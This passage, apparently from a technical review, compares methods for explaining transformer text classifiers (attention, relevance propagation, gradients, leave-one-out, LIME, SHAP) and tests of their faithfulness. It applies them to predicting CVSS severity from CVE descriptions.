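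LRP methods also face theoretical objections. You et al. tested the equal-split rule on two small attention networks that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. The networks had no softmax, so the result doesn't carry over directly to BERT. They also suspect that the softmax rule is unreliable, because it uses the slope at the current input. When a softmax's inputs are large but similar, its weights look even, and the slope can miss the large change that removing a word would cause. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) add in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods for transformers ignore the model's information about word positions, which also violates conservation.

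### Combining attention with gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two methods in 2021 that add what raw attention and rollout lack, a link to the chosen logit. Achtibat and colleagues describe the earlier one as a version of rollout that weights attention with a combination of gradients and LRP-style relevance. The later one is simpler and uses only gradients. For each layer, it calculates

Ā = average over heads of max(0, G × A)

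A is a head's matrix of attention weights, G contains the gradients of the chosen logit with respect to those weights, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The method then adds the identity to each matrix and multiplies the results across layers, much as rollout does. Grad-SAM, a related method that Eggen and colleagues build on, uses the same product but averages it over all layers and heads.

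In the one-head example, the slope of a logit with respect to an attention weight is the value's effect on that logit.

| Word | Attention weight | Attention × gradient, None | Attention × gradient, Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| allows | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| unauthenticated | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 (was −0.20) |
| user | 0.10 | 0 (was −0.10) | 0.25 |

This method corrects the two worst faults of the raw weights. "Allows" drops from first place to a low score, and the scores now differ between None and Low. But the method replaces negative numbers with 0, so an analyst can't see that "user" counts against None. The replacement also makes it unclear how to explain a difference between logits. Subtracting the Low column from the None column gives "user" −0.25, but calculating the slopes for the difference first gives −0.35, which the method replaces with 0.

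The calculation takes little compute and needs no baseline. However, it tracks only attention, so a feed-forward network can influence the result through the gradients but receives no relevance of its own.

### How the methods compare

Three studies measured how well these scores predict the effect of removing or restoring words. Ali and colleagues started from a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the words with the highest scores first, and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The other two studies compared removing the most important words first with removing the least important first. Higher is better in every column, but the scales differ, so numbers are comparable only within a column. "Attention × gradient" refers to the later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

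| Method | Ali and colleagues: transformer, film-review sentences (SST-2) | Achtibat and colleagues: LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews (IMDb) | You and colleagues: BERT-base, film-review sentences (SST) | You and colleagues: BERT-base, film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | −0.01 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | −0.64 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.12 | – | – |
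| Integrated gradients | – | 1.23 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.821 | 1.61 | – | – |
| LRP with fixed attention weights (Ali) | 0.908 | 1.72 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | – | 2.50 | 0.83 | 6.36 |

The two LRP methods outperform the others in every comparison that includes them. Nearly all of the improvement Ali and colleagues found came from changing the LayerNorm step. That change alone raised the score from 0.847 to 0.907, while changing only the attention heads raised it to 0.855.

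Gradient times input did reasonably well in their study, but on LLaMA 2 it did hardly better than random order. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to gradients becoming noisier in deep models. A four-layer severity classifier may suffer less from this, but Chrysostomou and Aletras found that the method did poorly on BERT, which is a reason not to count on it.

Integrated gradients, the method with the strongest theoretical guarantees, did poorly on BERT. You et al. also compared each method's scores with the effect of removing single tokens, and for integrated gradients the correlation was about zero on both datasets (−0.05 and 0.00). This conflicts with Chrysostomou and Aletras, who found integrated gradients slightly better than attention. The studies used different tests and may have used different baselines, so it is uncertain how well the method works on BERT classifiers, but passing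 the completeness check is clearly not enough to show that its scores are reliable.

It is also unclear whether AttnLRP is worth the extra effort for a BERT classifier. It was better on LLaMA 2 and on the short sentences, but slightly worse on the full reviews. Its correlation with single-token removal on the sentences was 0.22, against 0.52 for the version with fixed attention weights. On the reviews, the two were almost equal (0.25 and 0.26). You et al. traced most of the difference to the middle and later layers. For a small severity classifier, the simpler version looks like the better starting point because it takes one backward pass, keeps the signs and needs no baseline.

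Ali and colleagues were testing their own method, as were Achtibat and colleagues, and none of the three studies used security text. For You and colleagues, removal is the standard, and LRP should approximate it with less computation because removal takes one forward pass per token. That is a lot of computation for long documents and large models. A CVE description of 50 tokens needs only 50 forward passes per metric, which is less computation than integrated gradients with 50 steps.

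## Measuring importance by removing words

Removing a word from the description and running the model again shows how much that word affects the output. This requires only the ability to send text to the severity model and read its probabilities, so it works even when a vendor keeps the gradients, attention weights and other internals secret. Removal is also a useful comparison for saliency scores because the two methods calculate importance differently.

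The three common procedures are leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values. They differ mainly in how many words they remove at once.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and records the change in the chosen output F:

score_i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Suppose a Privileges Required classifier gives None a logit 2 higher than Low's. If removing "unauthenticated" reduces that difference to 0.5, the word scores 1.5. If removing "user" raises the difference from 2 to 2.4, that word scores −0.4. The procedure involves no randomness, and a 50-word description takes 51 runs, one on the full text and one with each word removed. Each run returns the logits for None, Low and High together, so the same 51 runs can explain any of them or the difference between two. Explaining eight classifiers takes 408 runs.

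Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label when a word is erased. They found negative scores especially useful for explaining mistakes. In a very positive review that called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", deleting "bonehead" helped their recurrent model recognise the rating. An analyst could look for misleading words this way in CVE records that already have an expert vector. New records have no correct label yet, so the calculation must use the predicted value.

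Leave-one-out fails when words are redundant. In the earlier example, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), it gives 0 to both "unauthenticated" and "without logging in", as gradients do. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates both failures with a network of this kind. A phrase can therefore be important even if leave-one-out and a gradient method both give it zero.

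The opposite error occurs when two words affect the output only together, as "no" and "authentication" might. If the output is min(x₁, x₂), deleting either word lowers it from 1 to 0. Each word therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, although the output with both words present was only 1.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes words in random groups and then works out each word's share of the effect. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does with a text:

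1. It picks a random number between 1 and the number of different words in the text.
2. It picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them.
3. It runs the model on the shortened text and records the probability of the chosen class.
4. It repeats this, 5,000 times by default.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the words that were present.

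The formula is b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, where z_j is 1 if word *j* was present and 0 if not. The coefficient b_j is the word's score. The fit minimises the squared errors, and versions closer to the original text count for more. If *r* is the share of different words that a version lacks, its weight is

w = exp(−(1 − √(1 − r))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν defaults to 0.25. At that value, a version missing 10% of the words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has a weight of 0.50, and one missing 90% has a weight of 0.02.

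LIME's scores for the two redundant phrases depend heavily on how the versions of the text are weighted. With equal weights on all four versions, the best formula is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so each phrase scores 0.5. If the version without either phrase had no weight, the best formula would be the constant 1, and both phrases would score 0, as in leave-one-out. The equal-weight formula also gives 1.25 for the full text, where the model's output is 1, so LIME's scores don't have to add up to the prediction.

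Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They proved that LIME gives sensible scores for linear models and simple decision trees, but their proof doesn't cover transformers.

The random choice of versions is another source of variation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook it. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the scores stabilize as the number of versions grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of different words. That is a worst case, and far fewer versions are probably enough in practice, but the default of 5,000 is not guaranteed to be enough. Running LIME twice with different random seeds is an easy way to check how much the scores vary.

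LIME can still reveal serious problems. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

### Shapley values

Imagine adding the words of a description to an empty text in random order, and noting how much the output rises as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

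φ_i = sum over sets S without word i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

Here *n* is the number of words, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word *i*.

In min(1, x₁ + x₂), whichever phrase is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other leaves it unchanged. Each phrase therefore contributes 1 in one of the two possible orders and 0 in the other. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5, which is also its integrated gradients score.

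Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The scores and the output for an empty text add up to the prediction.
- A word that isn't in the text scores 0.
- If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much in every context, its score doesn't fall.

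An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the words. For 50 words that means 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore takes a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula, much as LIME does, but gives a subset with *k* of the *n* words the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k))

C(n, k) is the number of subsets that contain k of the n words. In a text of 50 words, the subsets with 49 words have a combined weight of 1, as do the subsets with one word, while the subsets with 25 words have a combined weight of 0.08. Nearly empty texts, which LIME almost ignores, matter as much here as nearly complete ones. The full and the empty text have infinite weight, so the formula must match the model's output exactly for those two texts.

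| Method | Runs for 50 different words, per metric | Random part | Scores if either phrase is enough | Scores if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51 | None | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME | 5,000 by default | Which words each version lacks | 0.5 and 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.5 and 0.5 (equal weights) |
| Exact Shapley values | About 1.1 quadrillion | None | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
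| Kernel SHAP | The user decides | Which subsets it samples | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last two columns are a good reason to run leave-one-out alongside SHAP. Shapley values divide the credit sensibly in both cases, but they are identical, so an analyst can't use them to tell two independent reasons from one reason made of two words. Leave-one-out gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

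Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 altered texts per explanation for both SHAP and LIME, because scores vary noticeably between runs when fewer are used. They also fixed the random seed, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how much they would change with another seed.

Computing time is a problem mainly for large collections. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that explaining predictions for 137,778 patients would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they advise against both. But that is only about 8 seconds per patient with SHAP and 2 with LIME, and an analyst with one CVE record could wait that long. Their faithfulness results are more worrying. In 9 combinations of model and task, integrated gradients beat LIME every time and SHAP 7 times, and LIME did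 worse than random scores in 3. However, they gave LIME only 200 samples, and their data were medical codes and laboratory results, so the ranking may be different for text.

### What removing a word does to the text

All these scores depend on what the model receives in place of the missing word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five options, none of which produces the kind of text a classifier normally sees in training. Here is each option applied to the first word of "Authenticated users can delete files that they do not own."

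| Option | What the model receives | Why it is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "Users can delete files that they do not own." | This version reads well, but most deletions leave broken sentences |
| Use a mask token | A mask token, then "users can delete files…" | Fine-tuning texts normally contain no mask tokens |
| Use a zero vector | An empty position, then "users can delete files…" | No word in the vocabulary has this vector |
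| Block attention to the word | The full text, with one token that the others can't use | Training texts have no such gaps |
| Average over likely replacements | "Remote users can…", "Local users can…" and so on | The sentences are fluent, but they describe flaws that nobody reported |

Deleting a word can replace one piece of evidence with another, even when the remaining text is fluent. Without "Authenticated", the example seems to mean that anyone can delete the files. An analyst would probably change Privileges Required from Low to None, since descriptions of flaws that need no account often don't mention accounts. The score for "Authenticated" therefore compares the original description with one that suggests None, although it was meant to compare it with one that leaves the question open.

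Deleting "not" changes the meaning even more. "Authenticated users can delete files that they do own" describes a normal feature, not a vulnerability. A good Integrity classifier's output should change sharply, which would give "not" a high score. The score correctly measures the deletion's effect, but it doesn't show that the model treats "not" as a sign of damage to data. In "does not affect stored data", the same word would be evidence against damage.

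Replacing a word with likely alternatives keeps the sentence grammatical, but the score then compares the word with those alternatives. Suppose the model gives Low a probability of 90% for the original sentence, 30% with "Authenticated" deleted, 20% with "Remote" in its place and 80% with "Registered". If a language model assigns the two replacements equal probability, their average is 50%, so "Authenticated" scores 0.40, compared with 0.60 under deletion. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues mention a version of LIME in which a large language model writes the altered texts, but they left it out because it would have taken too much computation for their 5,000 abstracts.

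Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP handles a missing word by taking the model's expected output given the remaining words, but the usual calculation fills in that word as if it were independent of the others. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence never are. Two SHAP programs can therefore give different scores for the same prediction even if neither has a bug.

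Researchers disagree about why unfamiliar text is a problem. According to Hase and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a particular trained model, the cause is clear, since the replacement changed the prediction. They object instead that a model's response to strange text depends on chance factors such as its random starting values. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words. Masking a word always gives the model the same input, a lone mask token, and its training data doesn't determine how it should respond. Every explanation would depend on that arbitrary response.

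Their solution is to add a shortened copy of each training text, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This made models much more robust to token removal and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. They found it far more effective than choosing a better replacement for the removed tokens. A team that trains its own severity classifier could do the same, but for an existing model the practical option is to try two ways of removing words and check whether the importance ranking stays the same.

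### How often the methods disagree

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, two SHAP variants and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, on 500 texts from each of five datasets. When pairs of closely related methods are left out, the average Kendall's τ was 0.43 for a recurrent model but 0.11 for DistilBERT, which means that two methods put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order. Agreement on DistilBERT is low even without DeepLIFT, since the average τ between LIME and integrated gradients is 0.17.

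Attention rollout had an average τ of 0.17 with the other methods on DistilBERT, so it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. Neely and colleagues point out that several different rankings may be equally faithful to a complicated model.

A ranking of all words includes many that hardly matter, so the top few are more relevant to a display. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the 11 highest-scoring words from six methods, using an LSTM on news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, because swapping two neighbouring words counts as two mismatches. Agreement was higher when shared words were counted regardless of rank, with an overlap of 61% between gradients and gradient times input.

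Most recently, Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared the top 20 tokens from five methods on DeBERTa-v3. The average Jaccard index (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either list) was 0.27, which corresponds to 8 or 9 shared tokens out of 20. It fell to 0.17 for an abstract from a vague category that the model rarely identified correctly. They suggest that low agreement between methods could be a warning about the prediction itself. The idea is worth testing on Privileges Required, but their comparison covered only five abstracts.

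### Why they disagree and what to do about it

Much of the disagreement is legitimate, because the scores answer different questions.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | How large a share does this token have in the mixture that one attention head produces? |
| Gradient norm | How much could a tiny change to this word's embedding move the output? |
| Gradient × input | What would happen if the embedding shrank slightly towards zero? |
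| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from the baseline to this text comes from this word? |
| Relevance propagation | What share of the logit reaches this word when fixed rules pass it back through the layers? |
| Leave-one-out | What would change if only this word were missing? |
| LIME | How much does this word add in a linear approximation of the model on shortened texts? |
| Shapley value | How much does this word add on average when the words arrive in random order? |

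Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually pointless to ask which of two explanations is correct before deciding what an explanation should measure. But explanations can also differ because the methods themselves are biased. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless sequences, such as random full stops and commas, with random labels, so no token or position should have scored higher on average. All six methods they tested still consistently scored some tokens or positions higher than others. On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but gave full stops higher scores than commas. Many CVE descriptions begin with the product's name, so a bias towards the first token could be mistaken for the model relying on the vendor.

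Data scientists have no settled way of dealing with disagreement between explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often run into it. In a separate survey, 86% of the responses described either using an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

A majority vote among methods can mislead because related methods tend to agree with each other. Three gradient methods can outvote LIME simply because there are three of them. However, Kamp and colleagues did find that the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased.

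When two explanations of a severity prediction disagree, it helps to check whether their settings match. They are comparable only if they use the same output, for example the logit for None or its lead over Low, and the same rule for merging word pieces. They may also handle repeated words differently. LIME deletes every occurrence of "user" at once, while leave-one-out may delete each occurrence separately. If the settings match, repeating the methods that use random sampling with new seeds shows how much of the difference is noise.

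A phrase with a high Shapley value and a leave-one-out score near 0 is probably redundant with another phrase in the description, and removing both together will confirm it. A 50-word text has only 1,225 pairs of words, so it is practical to test them all.

The analyst can then write a realistic alternative, such as "Administrators can delete files that they do not own", and see whether the prediction changes as it should. This avoids broken sentences and tests the distinction that matters for the score. Finding out which method is more faithful in general still requires deletion tests on many records. If the methods still differ on some words in a record, the display should show which method it uses and mark those words as uncertain.

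## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the prediction

If a severity model relied on the highlighted words, removing them should change its prediction more than removing other words would. Most faithfulness tests check this in some form. All of them can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test works and how random words would have scored.

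### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two tests that later studies often use. Both start from the probability that the model gives its predicted class:

Comprehensiveness = probability for the full text − probability without the highlighted words

Sufficiency = probability for the full text − probability for the highlighted words alone

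Suppose a Privileges Required classifier gives None a probability of 0.92, and a display highlights three words. Removing those words lowers the probability to 0.35, a drop of 0.57, which is the comprehensiveness score. Keeping only those words lowers it to 0.88, a drop of 0.04, which is the sufficiency score. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate that the prediction depended mostly on the highlighted words, so this display does well on both measures.

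The tests use the predicted class, so they work on new CVE records that have no expert vector. They also work on wrong predictions, where a faithful explanation should highlight the words that caused the error.

Either test can be misleading on its own. In the earlier example, "unauthenticated" and "without logging in" are each enough for the prediction, so highlighting only one phrase gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0. If "no" and "authentication" work only as a pair, highlighting one of them gives the best comprehensiveness, 1, but the worst sufficiency, also 1.

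Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also depend on how many words are highlighted. Highlighting the whole description gives a sufficiency of 0 and the highest possible comprehensiveness, so a fair comparison uses the same number of highlighted words for every method.

ERASER also includes passages that people marked as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues use agreement with those passages to measure plausibility, and they call the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question".

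### Comparing with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.57 is impressive only if removing three random words would lower the probability much less. To check, an evaluator can remove three random words from the same description, record the drop in probability, and repeat this 50 times. If the average drop is 0.05, the highlighted words clearly matter more than most, but an average drop of 0.45 probably means the description is so short that removing any few words disrupts the prediction.

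The random words should be comparable to the highlighted ones. Explanations mostly highlight content words, which can easily beat a random selection full of "the" and "of", so drawing only from content words makes the comparison harder. It also makes sense to match the number of tokens, since removing one file path can remove ten.

Eggen and colleagues kept the top 20% of tokens in each text, masked the others, and checked whether a BERT classifier still made the same predictions. On news topics (AG News), random tokens did surprisingly well, with an F1 score of 0.746, compared with 0.936 for tokens chosen by SHAP. On film reviews (IMDb), SHAP's tokens scored lower, at 0.859, but random tokens scored only 0.570, so SHAP's choice of words made a bigger difference there.

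### Deletion curves

Comprehensiveness for three words ignores the order of those words and everything ranked below them. A deletion curve tests more of the ranking:

1. Rank the words from most to least important.
2. Remove the top 10% and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls.
3. Do the same for the top 20%, 30% and so on.
4. Average the drops. Many papers call the result AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve.
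5. Repeat the procedure from the bottom of the ranking, where the drops should be small.

For the classifier above, removing the one, two or three highest-ranked words might lower the probability from 0.92 to 0.60, 0.40 or 0.35, an average drop of 0.47. Removing the same number of lowest-ranked words might lower it to 0.91, 0.90 or 0.85, an average drop of 0.03. The difference between the two averages is 0.44.

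If words are ranked at random, the top and bottom words are both random selections, so this gap is 0 on average. A study that reports both directions therefore provides a comparison with chance even if it didn't test random highlighting.

For severity scoring, the evaluator should also record when the predicted value changes from None to Low, since the CVSS score doesn't change before that.

### Where removal tests go wrong

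Removal tests, like explanations based on removing words, give the model texts unlike those it was trained on. The probability may therefore drop because the text has gaps rather than because information is missing.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploits this weakness. The method adds a detector that recognises whether the model has received the full text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The system then changes its output only for the incomplete texts. Here are the results on Evidence Inference, ERASER's medical dataset, where the classifier's F1 score stayed at about 58%.

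| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Random highlighting went from the worst score to almost the best, although the explanations were no better than before. Only a dishonest developer would build such a detector, but a classifier can learn similar behavior by accident, for example by predicting Low for any text with several mask tokens. Comparing the scores with those for random words would expose the problem in both cases, as it does here, where LIME's 0.66 is only 0.01 above the score for random highlighting.

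A more thorough solution is to include incomplete texts in training, as Hase and colleagues did with shortened copies of the training texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this on a much larger scale. It trains a language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked, so missing words are normal input for the model. A severity classifier based on such a model would probably still need masked examples in its fine-tuning data.

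Redundancy is still a problem when the inputs are familiar to the model. If either of two phrases is sufficient for the prediction, a faithful display that highlights only one can have a comprehensiveness of 0, because the other phrase remains. A deletion curve helps if the ranking puts both phrases near the top, since the probability then falls when the second is removed. If the number of highlighted words is fixed, the evaluator can look for other phrases with the same meaning and remove them along with the highlighted one.

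Tests that remove words also favor leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP, because these methods score words by removing them. The advantage is largest when the method and the test replace removed words in the same way. If both use mask tokens, a model's unusual reaction to the mask can raise a word's score in the explanation and then make the word look important in the test. Using masks for the explanation and plain deletion for the test reduces this overlap.

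Agreement between methods doesn't show that the highlighted words drove the prediction, because related methods tend to agree. In the comparison by Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, SHAP and LIME had the highest average agreement of any pair (a Jaccard index of 0.31 for the top 20 tokens), and SHAP and attention × gradient had the lowest (0.19). With only one abstract per category, the difference could also be due to chance. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues did not run deletion tests and leave them for future work.

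### Retraining, random weights and planted shortcuts

Some tests avoid the trained model's reaction to damaged text, but they have weaknesses of their own.

In the "remove and retrain" (ROAR) test, the evaluator removes the top-ranked words from every training and test description, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls much further than it does after removing random words, the top-ranked words were informative. Retraining ensures that the test descriptions have gaps like those in the model's training data.

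A model retrained without the highlighted words isn't the model that made the original predictions. If "unauthenticated" is removed from every description, the new model can learn to use "without logging in", and accuracy may hardly fall even though the original model relied entirely on "unauthenticated". The new model can also learn the label from the position of the gaps if a method mostly removes words from the beginning of descriptions labelled None and from the end of those labelled Low. The test evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the words highlighted in one CVE record drove the prediction for that record.

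The weight randomisation test, which Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues describe as a sanity check, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. An explanation that depends on what the model has learned should change completely. If the word rankings from before and after still have a correlation of 0.9, the method is probably responding to something else, such as word position or rare words. Passing the test proves little, because a method that ranks words at random would also pass.

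A related test compares explanations for two classes. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) computed the rank correlation between each method's scores for the predicted class and for another class. Raw attention and rollout scored 1.00 on all four main datasets with BERT because neither uses the logits, so their scores are the same for every class. Of the other ten methods, six scored below 0.05 on every dataset, and five of those six use gradients. The other four scored higher, and one version of relevance propagation scored highest, at 0.86 to 0.96. One of the six methods below 0.05, which multiplies attention by its gradient, had the worst deletion results in the study.

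**Planting a shortcut.** The only way to know the right explanation is to create it. Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a test that does this. Applied to a severity model, it would work like this:

1. Invent a token, such as "zqx".
2. Insert it into some training descriptions and set their label to Privileges Required: High.
3. Train the classifier.
4. Insert the token into new descriptions and confirm that the model now predicts High.
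5. Check how often each explanation method ranks "zqx" first.

Step 4 is essential because missing a shortcut counts as a method's failure only if the model learned that shortcut. Bastings and colleagues also used shortcuts that depend on context or on the order of two tokens. They found that some popular methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts, and recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

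However, a planted token is much easier to find than most real shortcuts. A severity model might rely on a vendor's writing style, which is spread over many ordinary words. A method that finds "zqx" every time could still miss that.

### Comparisons on BERT and similar classifiers

CVSS-BERT based its choice of explanation method on a ranking by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They compared several kinds of explanation across several tasks and types of model, and concluded that gradient-based methods did best overall. This was a reasonable basis in 2021, but the overall ranking partly reflected how well the highlighted words matched human annotations, which measures plausibility. "Gradient-based" is also too broad a category to guide a choice now, since gradient times input and integrated gradients have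 each done poorly in some tests on BERT.

Eggen and colleagues tested newer combinations on BERT classifiers and compared them with random scores. Each pair of numbers lists comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

| Method | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070, 0.279 | 0.039, 0.302 | 0.020, 0.296 |
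| Attention from CLS | 0.134, 0.221 | 0.133, 0.237 | 0.087, 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM (attention × positive gradients, all tokens) | 0.152, 0.191 | 0.115, 0.229 | 0.086, 0.201 |
| Attention × positive gradients, from CLS only | 0.227, 0.153 | 0.236, 0.208 | 0.144, 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219, 0.149 | 0.178, 0.179 | 0.163, 0.160 |

These values are averages over several cut-offs, including 0%, where no words are removed and the drop is zero. This lowers the comprehensiveness scores, so they aren't comparable with the 0.57 in the example above.

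Every method, including attention alone, beats random highlighting on every dataset. Adding gradients helps most when the method uses only the attention from CLS. Eggen and colleagues present this version as a Shapley value, but they also show that the Shapley calculation only rescales the scores and doesn't change their ranking. The improvement over Grad-SAM therefore comes from using only CLS attention. This version takes one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes.

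On IMDb, the CLS version has the higher comprehensiveness, but SHAP has the better sufficiency. SHAP may also be better than these results suggest, because Eggen and colleagues ranked words by the absolute size of their scores. The test therefore removes words that count strongly against the predicted class along with words that support it. Removing "user" from a None prediction, for example, would raise the probability of None and lower comprehensiveness. Of the methods in the table, only SHAP gives negative scores, so only SHAP can be penalized this way.

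Han and colleagues report a much larger advantage for their own method, Contrast-CAT. It compares a word's vectors inside the model with those from a reference text for which the model gives the class being explained a probability below 0.1%. It multiplies the differences by the gradient and the attention weights, then sums the results across all layers. It does this for 30 reference texts and averages the explanations that do best in a deletion test.

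The next table shows the gap between removing the most important words first and removing the least important words first, averaged over Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDb reviews. A random order would score about 0. AttCAT multiplies each word's internal vectors by gradients and attention weights, and TIS measures the effect of masking groups of tokens.

| Model | Raw attention | Rollout | AttCAT | TIS | Contrast-CAT |
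|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 | – | 0.58 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.07 | – | 0.44 |

Contrast-CAT scores highest on all five models, but most of its lead comes from selecting explanations with the same kind of test used to evaluate them. On BERT, its average drop when the most important words are removed first is 0.696. Without the selection step it is 0.556, compared with 0.534 for TIS, the best competitor. The selection step therefore accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.16 lead. Searching for words whose removal changes the prediction is a legitimate way to build an explanation, but explanations built this way are expected to score well on a removal test. A fairer comparison would give AttCAT and TIS the same selection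 step, or evaluate all three methods with planted shortcuts.

Attention multiplied by its gradient seems to rank words backwards on BERT. Removing the words it ranked highest lowered the probability by only 0.07 on average, while removing the words it ranked lowest lowered it by 0.69. The gap is −0.62, the exact opposite of Contrast-CAT's, so changing the sign of every score would put this simple method level with Contrast-CAT. The reversal could come from a sign convention, for example if the code used the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of the class score. Someone who had removed only the highest-ranked words would have concluded that the method fails to find the words that matter.

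### Tests for models that write their answer

Some newer severity models are language models that write the CVSS vector as text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined tests for such models and found a serious fault in a recent test.

The "soft" test keeps or removes each word at random, using the word's importance score as the probability of keeping it. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the trials. The test then measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Removing words at random avoids an arbitrary cut-off between highlighted and other words, but a method that assigns higher importance scores keeps more words and therefore does better.

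For example, one method might give four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another might give them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.2, so the first will usually look more faithful.

In an experiment with Llama on IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-type methods kept 18 to 21. On this version of the soft sufficiency test, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and the four methods got 0.086 to 0.089. Taken at face value, these results would mean that random highlighting was more faithful than integrated gradients.

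Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. Squaring the first set of scores above gives the second set, so the two methods tie, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as one number.

With this correction, random scores came last on average in the sufficiency test for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But in the comprehensiveness test, random scores on average beat three of the eight real methods on one model, and beat two and tied with a third on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the wrong words highest.

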